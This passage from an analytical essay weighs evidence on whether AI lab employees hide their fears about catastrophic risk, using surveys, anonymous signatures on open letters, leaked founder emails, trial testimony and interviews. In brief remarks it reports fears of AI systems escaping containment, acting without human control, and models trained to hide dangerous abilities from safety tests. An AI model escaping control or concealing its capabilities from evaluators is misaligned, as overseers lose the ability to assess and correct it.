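Whether the extra noise is worth accepting depends on how much people hide when asked directly. Political scientists have studied this with another indirect method, the list experiment. Half the respondents see a list of, say, four harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers can then compare that figure with the share who agree when asked directly.

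Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed 30 years of these comparisons in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020) and found that the difference was typically less than 10 percentage points, and close to zero on some subjects. If lab staff behaved like the people in those studies, and 40 percent of them privately put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, more than 30 percent would probably say so in a direct survey.

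Lab staff may not behave like the respondents in these experiments. Most of the experiments asked members of the public about matters such as prejudice or voting, and few respondents had millions of dollars in equity to lose. The review also measures what people hide from a pollster, who normally keeps their answers confidential. An employee speaking to a newspaper under their own name has more to fear, so the gap between private belief and public statement could be considerably larger than 10 points.

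Randomised response could still be useful for surveying a whole lab. With 400 people and a true share of 40 percent, it gives a more accurate estimate than a direct question if concealment exceeds about 4 percentage points. It is much less useful for a single safety team. Even if everyone on a 40-person team took part, the coin tosses alone would produce a standard error of about 14 points, more than the concealment Blair and colleagues typically found. A plain anonymous question would probably be more accurate, provided the team trusted whoever was asking.

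## Named and anonymous signatures on open letters

Some open letters by lab employees let each person sign by name or anonymously. Since 2024, three such letters have received more than 2,000 staff signatures in total. Everyone who signs a letter endorses the same text, so the share who sign anonymously is a rough measure of how risky signers feel it is to be identified.

The anonymous share of signatures is a seriously flawed measure because it ignores people who don't sign at all. Suppose 100 people at each of two labs agree with a letter. At the first lab, where staff feel safe speaking, 80 sign by name, 15 sign anonymously and 5 don't bother to sign. At the second, where staff are frightened, 8 sign by name, 2 sign anonymously and 90 don't sign because they don't trust the organisers to keep a secret. The anonymous share is 16 percent at the first lab and only slightly higher, 20 percent,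 at the second, although speaking feels far more dangerous there.

People also withhold their names for reasons unrelated to their employer. They may fear online harassment or visa trouble, or dislike publicity. Others may sign by name because their boss did.

### A Right to Warn

In June 2024, a few weeks after the press revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, but their demands were about speech. They wanted companies to stop banning or punishing risk-related criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other processes had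 failed.

Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" did so anonymously. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, TIME reported. All four current OpenAI employees withheld their names, compared with two of the seven former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person working at a frontier lab who signed by name.

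The signatories explained the anonymity: "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation." That is good evidence that some OpenAI staff were afraid, but poor evidence of how many. People who organise a letter about retaliation are likely to fear it more than their colleagues do. The group was also small, so if two more of the 13 had given their names, the anonymous share would have dropped to 31 percent.

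### We Will Not Be Divided

The second letter appeared in February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models. Employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to refuse the same demands, which concerned mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human oversight. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what staff think about catastrophic risk, but better evidence of how willing they were to press their employers on a controversial subject.

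More than 200 people had signed the letter by the evening of 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that about half the signatories were anonymous when the total had passed 450. By 28 February, 573 people from Google and 93 from OpenAI had signed, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the total at almost a thousand.

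The organisers described themselves as independent of any AI company or political group. They checked that each signatory was a current employee, and said they then deleted the identifying details of those who wanted to stay anonymous. Signatories still had to trust the organisers until the deletion, and nobody can recheck the anonymous half of the list.

Many of the people who withheld their names may have feared the US government more than their employers. The letter also opposed the government, which was threatening to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". OpenAI's leaders turned out to be sympathetic. Engadget reports that on 27 February Sam Altman told staff the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in March more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist,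 Jeff Dean, put their names to a court brief supporting Anthropic.

### Pacing the Frontier

The third letter is the largest and the most closely related to catastrophic risk. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, warns that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organised it, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

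A copy of the list saved that evening has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (23.5 percent) are anonymous. The anonymous entries still include an employer, so companies can be compared.

| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24.0% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 17.6% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35.1% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 17.7% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 16.7% |
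| All | 1,134 | 267 | 23.5% |

Some signatures counted as named do not give a full name. One OpenAI employee appears only as "Roon", an online pseudonym, and says the organisers preferred it to the real name on the form. A few others give a single name, such as "Jun" or "Winston".

Google's anonymous share is twice OpenAI's, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. One possible reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, while news reports mention no endorsement from Google. But this explanation does not fit Meta well. On the day the letter came out, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). Yet 51 of the 62 signatories from Meta gave their names.

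Meta's staff may have felt safe because their chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed too. Or perhaps only the boldest signed, as at the frightening lab in the example above. Elon Musk's xAI is an extreme case, since Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it was conspicuously missing from the list. If nobody at a lab signs, there is no share of anonymous signatures to measure, however risky its staff think it is to speak.

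### Why signing was cheap

For most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, signing meant agreeing with their bosses. Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other cofounders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted by Mowshowitz, was about as strong as the letter, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace" it. The two companies endorsed the letter only after it was online, so the earliest signatories may not have counted on their support. Even so, the letter contained no criticism of any employer, and its request was directed at the government.

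Nanda signed by name again. He had argued in 2025 that safety researchers should avoid statements that make managers see them as troublemakers, so he presumably didn't expect this one to do so. He called having the option to change pace "obviously good". William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had signed the 2024 letter as former OpenAI employees, also signed by name, this time as Anthropic employees.

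Although they had little to lose by giving their names, 128 people at Anthropic anonymously signed a letter that their chief executive also signed. Some may not have known that he would. But the number suggests that perhaps a fifth or a quarter of people will sign almost any letter anonymously, for reasons that have little to do with their employer. If so, only anonymity above that level is a sign of fear of the employer, and most of that excess would be at Google.

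| Letter | Who was asked to act | Signatories at the time of the count | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | AI companies, including the signatories' own | 13 | 46% |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | The leaders of Google and OpenAI | More than 450 | About 50% |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government | 1,134 | 23.5% |

The anonymous share was about twice as high on the two letters that asked employers to change their behaviour as on the July letter. The mix of companies changed between February and July, so the lower share in July does not mean that lab staff had become half as afraid. Google employees, who were the most likely to sign the July letter anonymously, made up 86 percent of the February letter's signatories at the end of February. If the July letter had drawn the same mix of Google and OpenAI staff, about 33 percent of its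 signatures would have been anonymous, and the difference from February would shrink from 27 points to 17. Differences in the letters' subjects, their opponents and the companies' own positions could all account for the rest, but three letters are too few to separate these causes.

Signing a letter may have few consequences at first but more later. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the three researchers OpenAI fired about two months later, had all signed by name. Nothing connects the firings to the letter, which OpenAI had endorsed, but the firings may make colleagues warier of signing the next one.

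### How many of the staff signed

The number of signatories kept growing after the first day and reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). It is hard to work out what share of the staff this represents because published headcounts differ so much.

Mowshowitz quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided each lab's signatures on the evening of 28 July by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3 percent for OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind (199 of 10,219). LinkedIn's figure for OpenAI looks high, because Tetley (2026) reports that the company had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. With those headcounts, the 350 signatories would be 4.4 to 7.8 percent of staff.

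The share of DeepMind's staff who signed can't be calculated, because the letter was open to employees from across Google and the list doesn't consistently distinguish DeepMind from the rest of the company. Some signatories work on cloud computing and state no connection to DeepMind. The 199 Google signatures equal 0.1 percent of the nearly 200,000 people employed by Alphabet, Google's parent company, but the true share of DeepMind's staff is probably much closer to Trask's estimate.

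At least nine in ten employees of each company had not signed when Trask counted. Some probably disagreed with the letter, and others may not have seen it or may never sign open letters. Mowshowitz points out that senior staff were overrepresented among the signatories. That fits Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned, but it may also be because organisers have good reason to approach famous people first, and famous people have less to fear from signing.

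The number of signatures also depends on a letter's subject. At Google, 573 people had signed the military letter within about two days, three times as many as signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. At OpenAI, more people signed *Pacing the Frontier* (330) than the military letter (93). Neither letter alone is a reliable measure of which company's staff were more willing to speak.

### One mild sentence, many beliefs

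The letter's request was deliberately mild. Mowshowitz, who supports it, identifies several choices that made it easier to sign: it asks for preparations rather than a slowdown, uses the new word "pacing" instead of "pause", and doesn't describe how bad things could get. A person can therefore sign without believing that AI is already dangerous, or that anyone will ever need to slow it down.

Seventy people commented on *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, all in a personal capacity, and they held very different beliefs despite signing the same sentence. David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, felt "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want such a slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that building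 things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them was "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

Other signatories were much calmer. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing a potentially extreme measure and wrote that "we may never need it". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected good outcomes but thought the chance of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, feared that an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

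Some signatories attached conditions that others would reject. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in too few hands. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down should mean moving effort into safety research, not doing less research.

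A few comments would have carried risks that signing alone did not. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was making catastrophic or existential risks "much more likely". Five of the 70 comments were anonymous. About 7 percent of named signatories left a comment, compared with 2 percent of anonymous ones. Anonymous signatories may have worried that their writing style would identify them.

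The anonymous signatories were not uniformly more alarmed than the named ones. One, at Anthropic, was terrified by how unprepared society is, and wrote that outsiders don't realise the debate inside the companies is whether AI will advance beyond human control "in two years or four". The public would be badly misinformed if this accurately described what lab staff privately discuss, but it can't describe everyone, since Hadfield works at the same company and signed the same letter. Another, at Google, wanted to be careful "even if the risk is very low", and one at Meta thought people had exaggerated what frontier models can do in cybersecurity.

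None of the 70 comments gives a probability of catastrophe, so they don't show how far anyone's public statements differ from their private beliefs. They do show how a joint statement can create such a gap. Suppose one signatory privately puts the risk at 40 percent and another at 2 percent, and both expect readers to infer a risk of about 10 percent. By signing, the first understates their own estimate by 30 percentage points and the second overstates theirs by 8.

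Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the letter mostly understates its signatories' concerns. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he complains that readers will take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes escape and hack other companies, while signatories may mean human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate and defends it as necessary to get so many names. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, sees the signatories differently. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause". Both could be right if they have different signatories in mind.

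Jacob Coxon's name is on the July list without a comment. Coxon's views may have hardened over the summer, but nothing in the signature alone suggested anything as stark as the resignation posts in September. Readers can infer a minimum level of concern from a signature on a mild letter, but almost nothing about how much more concerned the signer might be.

### What a joint letter adds to private agreement

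The letter may reveal little about what each signatory believes, but John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, saw another reason to sign it. He wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is stronger than private agreement. Ten researchers may all want a slowdown, and each may have learned from gossip that the other nine do too. But if none of them knows what the others have heard, each may still expect the others to hold back.

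Joe Carlsmith's example of two racing countries shows why this matters. The risk of extinction there was 50 percent from racing, 60 percent from holding back alone and 10 percent from holding back together. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then the safer choice when

10*q* + 60(1 − *q*) < 50

which is true whenever *q* is above 0.2. Now apply the same numbers to two labs whose leaders both accept them. If each leader sees only a 10 percent chance that the other will hold back, each calculates a 55 percent risk from holding back and a 50 percent risk from racing. Both race, although both would much prefer the outcome in which neither does.

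A private tip may not help. Suppose the first leader hears from a mutual friend that the second would gladly hold back if the first did. The second leader doesn't know about the tip, still sees a 10 percent chance of restraint and still plans to race. The first leader can work this out, and so races too. A public letter avoids the problem because both leaders see it and each knows that the other has seen it. Private conversations among thousands of employees at rival companies could hardly achieve the same thing, and Stephanie Chan of Google mentions in her comment that antitrust rules are another obstacle.

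The military letter used the same reasoning. Its organisers accused the Pentagon of dividing the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and wrote that this works only "if none of us know where the others stand". The Center for AI Safety also hoped to create common knowledge with its one-sentence statement of 2023, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Altman and Amodei both signed it, so lab leaders had already professed concern about extinction in public. The 2026 letter made it public that many of their staff, and the leaders of several rival labs, would support building the means to slow down.

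Anonymous signatures contribute to this, but less than named ones. A Google engineer who sees 67 anonymous colleagues on the list learns that they exist and that everyone else can see them too. But the engineer can't tell whether any of them is a manager or sits at the next desk, and so can't easily approach them to plan anything.

A letter also can't make anything common knowledge beyond what it says. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped that coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the labs could all see that the others "also think we need to slow this down". The letter doesn't show that, because Song and Sawyer signed it as well as Clyde.

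Common knowledge that every lab wants to stop may not be enough to end the race. Axios calls the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's numbers, a country whose rival holds back is safer if it holds back too, so they don't describe a prisoner's dilemma. But a leader who expects to win the race safely and make a fortune might still race, even if certain that every rival wanted to stop. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the chief executives who signed "could just stop."

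Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October share-sale filing as indicating that the company would not slow down alone. This fits the letter's claim that companies are under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, but a company with no intention of slowing down would say the same thing. Employees could make it easier to tell the two cases apart by signing a conditional pledge, for example to stop training larger models if most of their counterparts at the other leading labs did the same and an inspector could confirm it.

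## Leaked messages, court documents and private conversations

Someone messaging a colleague usually has no public audience in mind, unlike someone who signs an open letter or answers a survey knowing that the answer will be counted. Messages also have a name and date, so outsiders can compare them with what the sender was saying publicly at the time.

Outsiders see only the few private messages that a leaker, litigant or company had a reason to select and release. Suppose a lab's staff are mostly calm and write 100,000 messages about safety, of which one in a thousand sounds frightened. A lawyer suing the lab would have 100 frightened messages to choose from, enough for a legal complaint. Some staff also expect strangers to read what they write, as Google's employees had reason to after their "Communicate with Care" training.

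A frank and typical message reveals a gap if its sender publicly denied the belief or kept it from the public, but not if the sender was making the same point more politely in interviews.

### OpenAI's early emails

Elon Musk cofounded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and the dispute has made public hundreds of pages of the founders' emails and texts.

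OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. Musk and Altman gave the journalist Steven Levy an interview for the launch, in which Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Three weeks later Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, emailed Musk to object. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails (2026) reprints the message. Hassabis had seen OpenAI's founders "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI" in interviews, and he thought there were good arguments that their approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to a blog post that made the case.

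Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever replied the same day, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation. The blog post was about a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so fast that nobody has time to respond. Sutskever reasoned that if this happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enormous computing power build unsafe AI. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

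Here the founders do seem to have held something back. A researcher who joined OpenAI in January 2016 out of enthusiasm for open research might have wanted to know that two of its founders expected it to become less open. Musk's one-word reply is at least as revealing as Sutskever's email, because Musk was giving the interviews that Hassabis complained about. Altman received the email too, but he had spoken to Levy before Sutskever wrote it, and he may have disagreed with it or changed his mind.

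They soon disclosed the plan. Eleven weeks later Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted a reply to a Wired fact-checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman wrote that this was best in the short term, but that later it "might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk approved the wording. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Neither the reply nor the charter mentions recruitment, so this motive stayed private until 2024.

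The gap also concerned OpenAI's plans more than the danger of AI. Suppose Sutskever privately saw a 90 percent chance that OpenAI would stop sharing everything, and expected the public to infer 30 percent. He would have let people underestimate the company's future secrecy by 60 percentage points. His email doesn't show how likely he thought a catastrophe was, because it gives no probability of a hard takeoff and everything he wrote about danger is conditional.

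OpenAI released this email itself. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) quotes Musk's complaint that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. His "Yup" helped the company argue that he had agreed to less openness. In December 2024 OpenAI published a second batch to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. Neither side was looking for messages about how likely staff thought extinction was, so even if the released emails contain few such estimates, people at OpenAI may still have made them often.

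Redactions can also mislead readers. Early copies of the exchange left out Hassabis's name, which appears in The Verge's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Without it, a reader could have taken the critic for a disinterested safety expert. Hassabis ran a rival lab, and a well-funded group that gave its research away threatened his business, though he may also have been sincere.

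The founders' other private fears were mostly close to what they or their company said publicly.

| Private message | What the public heard | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2015: stopping humanity from developing AI is "almost definitely not" possible, so someone other than Google should do it first | Altman, February 2015: superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence | The public statement is more alarming |
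| Musk, November 2015: AI is "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat" | Musk, October 2014: AI is probably our biggest existential threat | Nearly the same |
| Brockman and Sutskever, September 2017: Hassabis or Musk could create an "AGI dictatorship" | OpenAI's charter, April 2018: the company will avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power | The fear became public without the names |

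AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. Brockman and Sutskever's email was about who would control such a system, not about a system that escapes control. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes their warning to Musk against any company structure under which "you could become a dictator". The public could not have known that OpenAI's founders feared this about each other.

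The same email is a reason not to assume that people are candid in private. In it, Sutskever admitted that he and Brockman had kept several important concerns from Musk and Altman "because we were afraid to" raise them, according to Internal Tech Emails, in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. They feared that the two men would think less of them or walk away. On New Year's Day 2018, little more than three months after the dictatorship email, Sutskever thanked Musk in another email and called him the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world". He may have meant it, but he was also writing to a major donor. People may find it harder to speak frankly to a donor or a boss than to a reporter.

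The starkest private forecast in the exhibits is a text message from February 2018. Shivon Zilis, a Musk associate who advised OpenAI, wrote to Musk that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* made the line famous. The forecast assumes that Hassabis wins the race, so it isn't an overall p(doom), and Zilis was trying to persuade Musk to intervene. Musk replied that he doubted he could make a meaningful difference. The founders sometimes gave exact percentages, but about the competition. In December 2018, for instance, Musk gave OpenAI a 0 percent chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google unless it changed dramatically.

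After an earlier release of emails, Nando de Freitas, who had worked under Hassabis at DeepMind, called most of their claims about the company "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). The emails are good evidence that OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind, but they do little to show that the fear was justified.

### The 2026 trial

Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Three weeks later the jury decided that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether anyone at OpenAI had misled people about safety.

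Testimony is public speech. Witnesses know that reporters are in the room, and each side calls people who will help its case. The oath gives witnesses a strong reason not to invent a meeting or a message, but less reason to report their beliefs accurately, because a prosecutor could hardly prove that someone who testified to a 5 percent risk really thought it was 20.

Before the trial, the lawyers argued over an estimate by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist hired by Musk's side. Russell put the existential risk from AGI at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, or about 10 to 26 percent in total, which is close to the figures that Hinton and Amodei have given publicly. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer asked the judge to keep the estimate from the jury, arguing that it had no scientific basis and could make jurors worry about their families. Musk's lawyers offered no figure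 of their own and pointed to estimates by industry leaders.

OpenAI's lawyer was arguing about what a jury should hear, so the argument may not reveal what the company really thinks, even though it can seem to conflict with the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Altman signed. A person can consistently believe that the risk is serious and that nobody can calculate it, which is roughly Hinton's position. The Durango Herald reported that AI's dangers came up in front of the jury despite a warning from the judge.

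Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that when she joined in 2021 it was "common for people to talk about AGI and safety issues", but that OpenAI became more focused on products over time (NeuronFeed, *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*). Piedmont Exedra reports that she left after the company dissolved her team in 2024, and that she thought it would be hard to achieve OpenAI's mission without such work.

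Campbell's testimony is useful evidence about conversation inside OpenAI, but it doesn't show what her colleagues believed. Even if she is right, they may not have become less worried. Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 employees often discuss safety, and the lab then hires 900 people to build and sell products, 90 of whom also discuss it often. The share who do so would fall from 60 to 15 percent without anyone changing their mind. Worried staff may also have stopped raising the subject.

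Much of the other testimony on safety was about Altman's honesty with colleagues. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a video deposition in which Mira Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She did not believe that was true. Former board member Tasha McCauley said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

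If Murati's account is correct, Altman privately gave a colleague false information about a safety review. This doesn't show how dangerous he thinks AI is, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating executives' private remarks as evidence of what they believe.

Brockman's private journal is a better example of convincing evidence, though it was about money. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reports that Brockman wrote the question in the title just days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The question and the assurance were on closely related subjects, and Brockman presumably expected nobody else to read the journal. Even so, he could have wondered how to get rich without having decided to break a promise. The exhibits that drew the most attention include nothing comparable about catastrophic risk.

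### Anthropic's messages and the next lawsuits

In June 2026, the New York Times published messages between Anthropic employees. These would show that staff were hiding alarm only if they went well beyond the company's public warnings. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) begins its timeline of the company's previous six months with a 19,000-word cautionary essay, and that June Anthropic also called for a global way to pause AI development. If an employee had privately told a colleague "this could kill us all", that would have been a blunter version of the company's public position.

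It would be much more informative to find a senior manager writing that Anthropic's warnings were exaggerated, or a tester writing that a particular model was more dangerous than the company had admitted. Messages about office politics, rivals or the government may be embarrassing, but they don't bear on what anyone believes about catastrophic risk.

Future court cases could be more useful than Musk's, which was mainly about OpenAI's structure and money. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including the attack on Hugging Face. If the case reaches discovery, messages about loss of control would be relevant, and the plaintiffs could request them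 from all five companies. Outsiders might then be able to compare what staff at different labs wrote about similar incidents.

### What lab staff told Gladstone AI

Some private views reach the public through an intermediary who promises not to name the speakers. The company Gladstone AI talked to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department.

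TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* describes some of the employees' concerns. One person worried that their lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another thought their lab couldn't contain an AGI that tried to escape, even though the lab expected to build AGI soon. Many technical staff privately thought their labs' security couldn't stop a skilled, persistent attacker from stealing their models. A person with "direct knowledge" of one lab believed it was gaming its safety tests. Developers can do this by training a model on the test questions, which may teach it to hide a dangerous ability without removing it.

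Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the report, told TIME that Gladstone had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who weren't convinced that their organisations would avoid catastrophe on their current path. That service is useful, but it will mostly attract people with concerns. Suppose 40 lab employees talk to an interviewer and 6 of them are alarmed. A report about security risks would naturally quote the 6, while a company that wanted to reassure its investors could quote the other 34. TIME's article also invites lab employees with concerns to contact its author, so the next article may draw on a similar group.

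An intermediary also chooses the words. "Lax approach to safety" is the report's description of what the employee said. The article's comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, in which people pull the trigger, find that they are fine and pull it again, comes from Edouard Harris, who also co-wrote the report. He was summing up what he had heard, and a lab employee might have put it more mildly or more strongly.

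Even with these weaknesses, the Gladstone interviews are better evidence of concealed worry than anything in OpenAI's early emails. According to Jeremie Harris, many of the people who raised concerns had considered going public but thought they would probably lose their influence over important decisions if they did. By his account, then, they deliberately kept quiet about worries that were more specific than what their bosses were saying. By 2024 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all publicly agreed that AI might cause human extinction, but they had not told the public that their own staff thought their containment or security was inadequate.

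Gladstone withheld names and employers, so outsiders cannot check whether any speaker had said something different on the record. None of the remarks in TIME's article includes a probability, so no one can tell how large the gap was for these speakers.

### What AI leaders told Axios

In July 2026 Axios reported that its journalists ask almost every AI leader they meet, in private, "What AI risk worries you most?" Almost all named a pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly for anyone to stop. They fear that someone could use AI to find genetic changes that make a disease more contagious or harder to detect, then have the altered pathogen synthesised.

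A month earlier, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta had signed an open letter warning about AI-derived bioweapons and asking for more safeguards. If they were among the leaders who privately gave Axios that answer, they had already expressed the same concern in public.

The leaders' answers also don't show how likely they think such a pandemic is. Axios calls the scenario plausible but not likely, and notes that some of AI's biggest optimists reject predictions of doom. It cites a study in which 272 researchers estimated a 12 percent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A leader who named the same danger might put the chance much lower or higher.

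An executive who talks to a journalist "in private" usually knows that the conversation may shape an article, even if the article doesn't name them. Their answer can serve the company's interests. A pathogen made by a criminal is someone else's doing, and Axios links it to open models, which anyone can modify and which compete with the closed models that several of these companies sell. A leader who was more afraid of their own company's systems escaping control would have had a reason not to say so.

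Almost all the leaders who spoke privately to Axios had named a human attacker with a virus as their top worry, while the public warnings in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, were about AI that kills everyone because people can't control it. If the leaders were candid, this is the reverse of what we would expect if people always kept their most frightening beliefs private. But the two groups contained different people, and someone's top worry needn't be the worst outcome they believe in. A fair comparison would require asking the same leaders for their probability of each disaster, once off the record and once on it.

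## What people say after they leave

Someone who has left a lab no longer needs a manager's approval to post and can't be fired for what they say. If a researcher sounded calm while employed and sounds frightened a month after resigning, a natural inference is that they were already afraid and the job kept them from saying so. One advantage of this comparison over surveys and leaked messages is that the same named person speaks publicly both times.

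The inference assumes that only the person's freedom to speak has changed. Often something else changed at about the same time.

| What else may be going on | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The person became more worried and resigned because of it | Calm private messages from a year earlier |
| The person fell out with managers | Harsh criticism of the company, but the same estimate of AI risk as before |
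| A new employer, audience or cause rewards alarm | Warnings that get stronger after the new job begins |
| Contracts or shares still discourage criticism | Franker statements once the contract ends or the shares are sold |

Someone who voices fears about AI after leaving a lab may not have hidden them while working there. They may have changed their mind, developed a grievance or taken a new job that affects what they say. Former staff who still sound calm may be holding back because they own shares in the lab or signed contracts such as OpenAI's old exit agreements or the secret one that a former Anthropic employee described in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*.

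Former employees who warn about AI risk may not have been hiding those fears while they worked at the lab. Suppose 100 researchers leave a lab, 20 of whom had been hiding serious fears. After leaving, 15 of those 20 speak out. So do 20 of the other 80, because they have changed their minds, resent a former boss or work for a campaign. The public then hears warnings from 35 former employees, of whom 15 (43 percent) had been hiding fears. If 4 of the other 80 had spoken out instead of 20, the share would be 15 of 19, or 79 percent. Nobody has measured how often former employees have other reasons to sound alarmed, so the best an outsider can do is compare what particular people said before, during and after their departure.

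### Leavers who had already warned the public

Geoffrey Hinton voiced fears about AI while he worked at Google, although his resignation in May 2023 is often described as the moment he finally revealed them. In 2015 he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in an exchange that The New Yorker published, that he was "in the camp that is hopeless" about whether advanced AI would be a force for good. He worried then that governments would use it to terrorise people, and he didn't expect advanced AI before 2070. In March 2023, still at Google, he told CBS News it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity.

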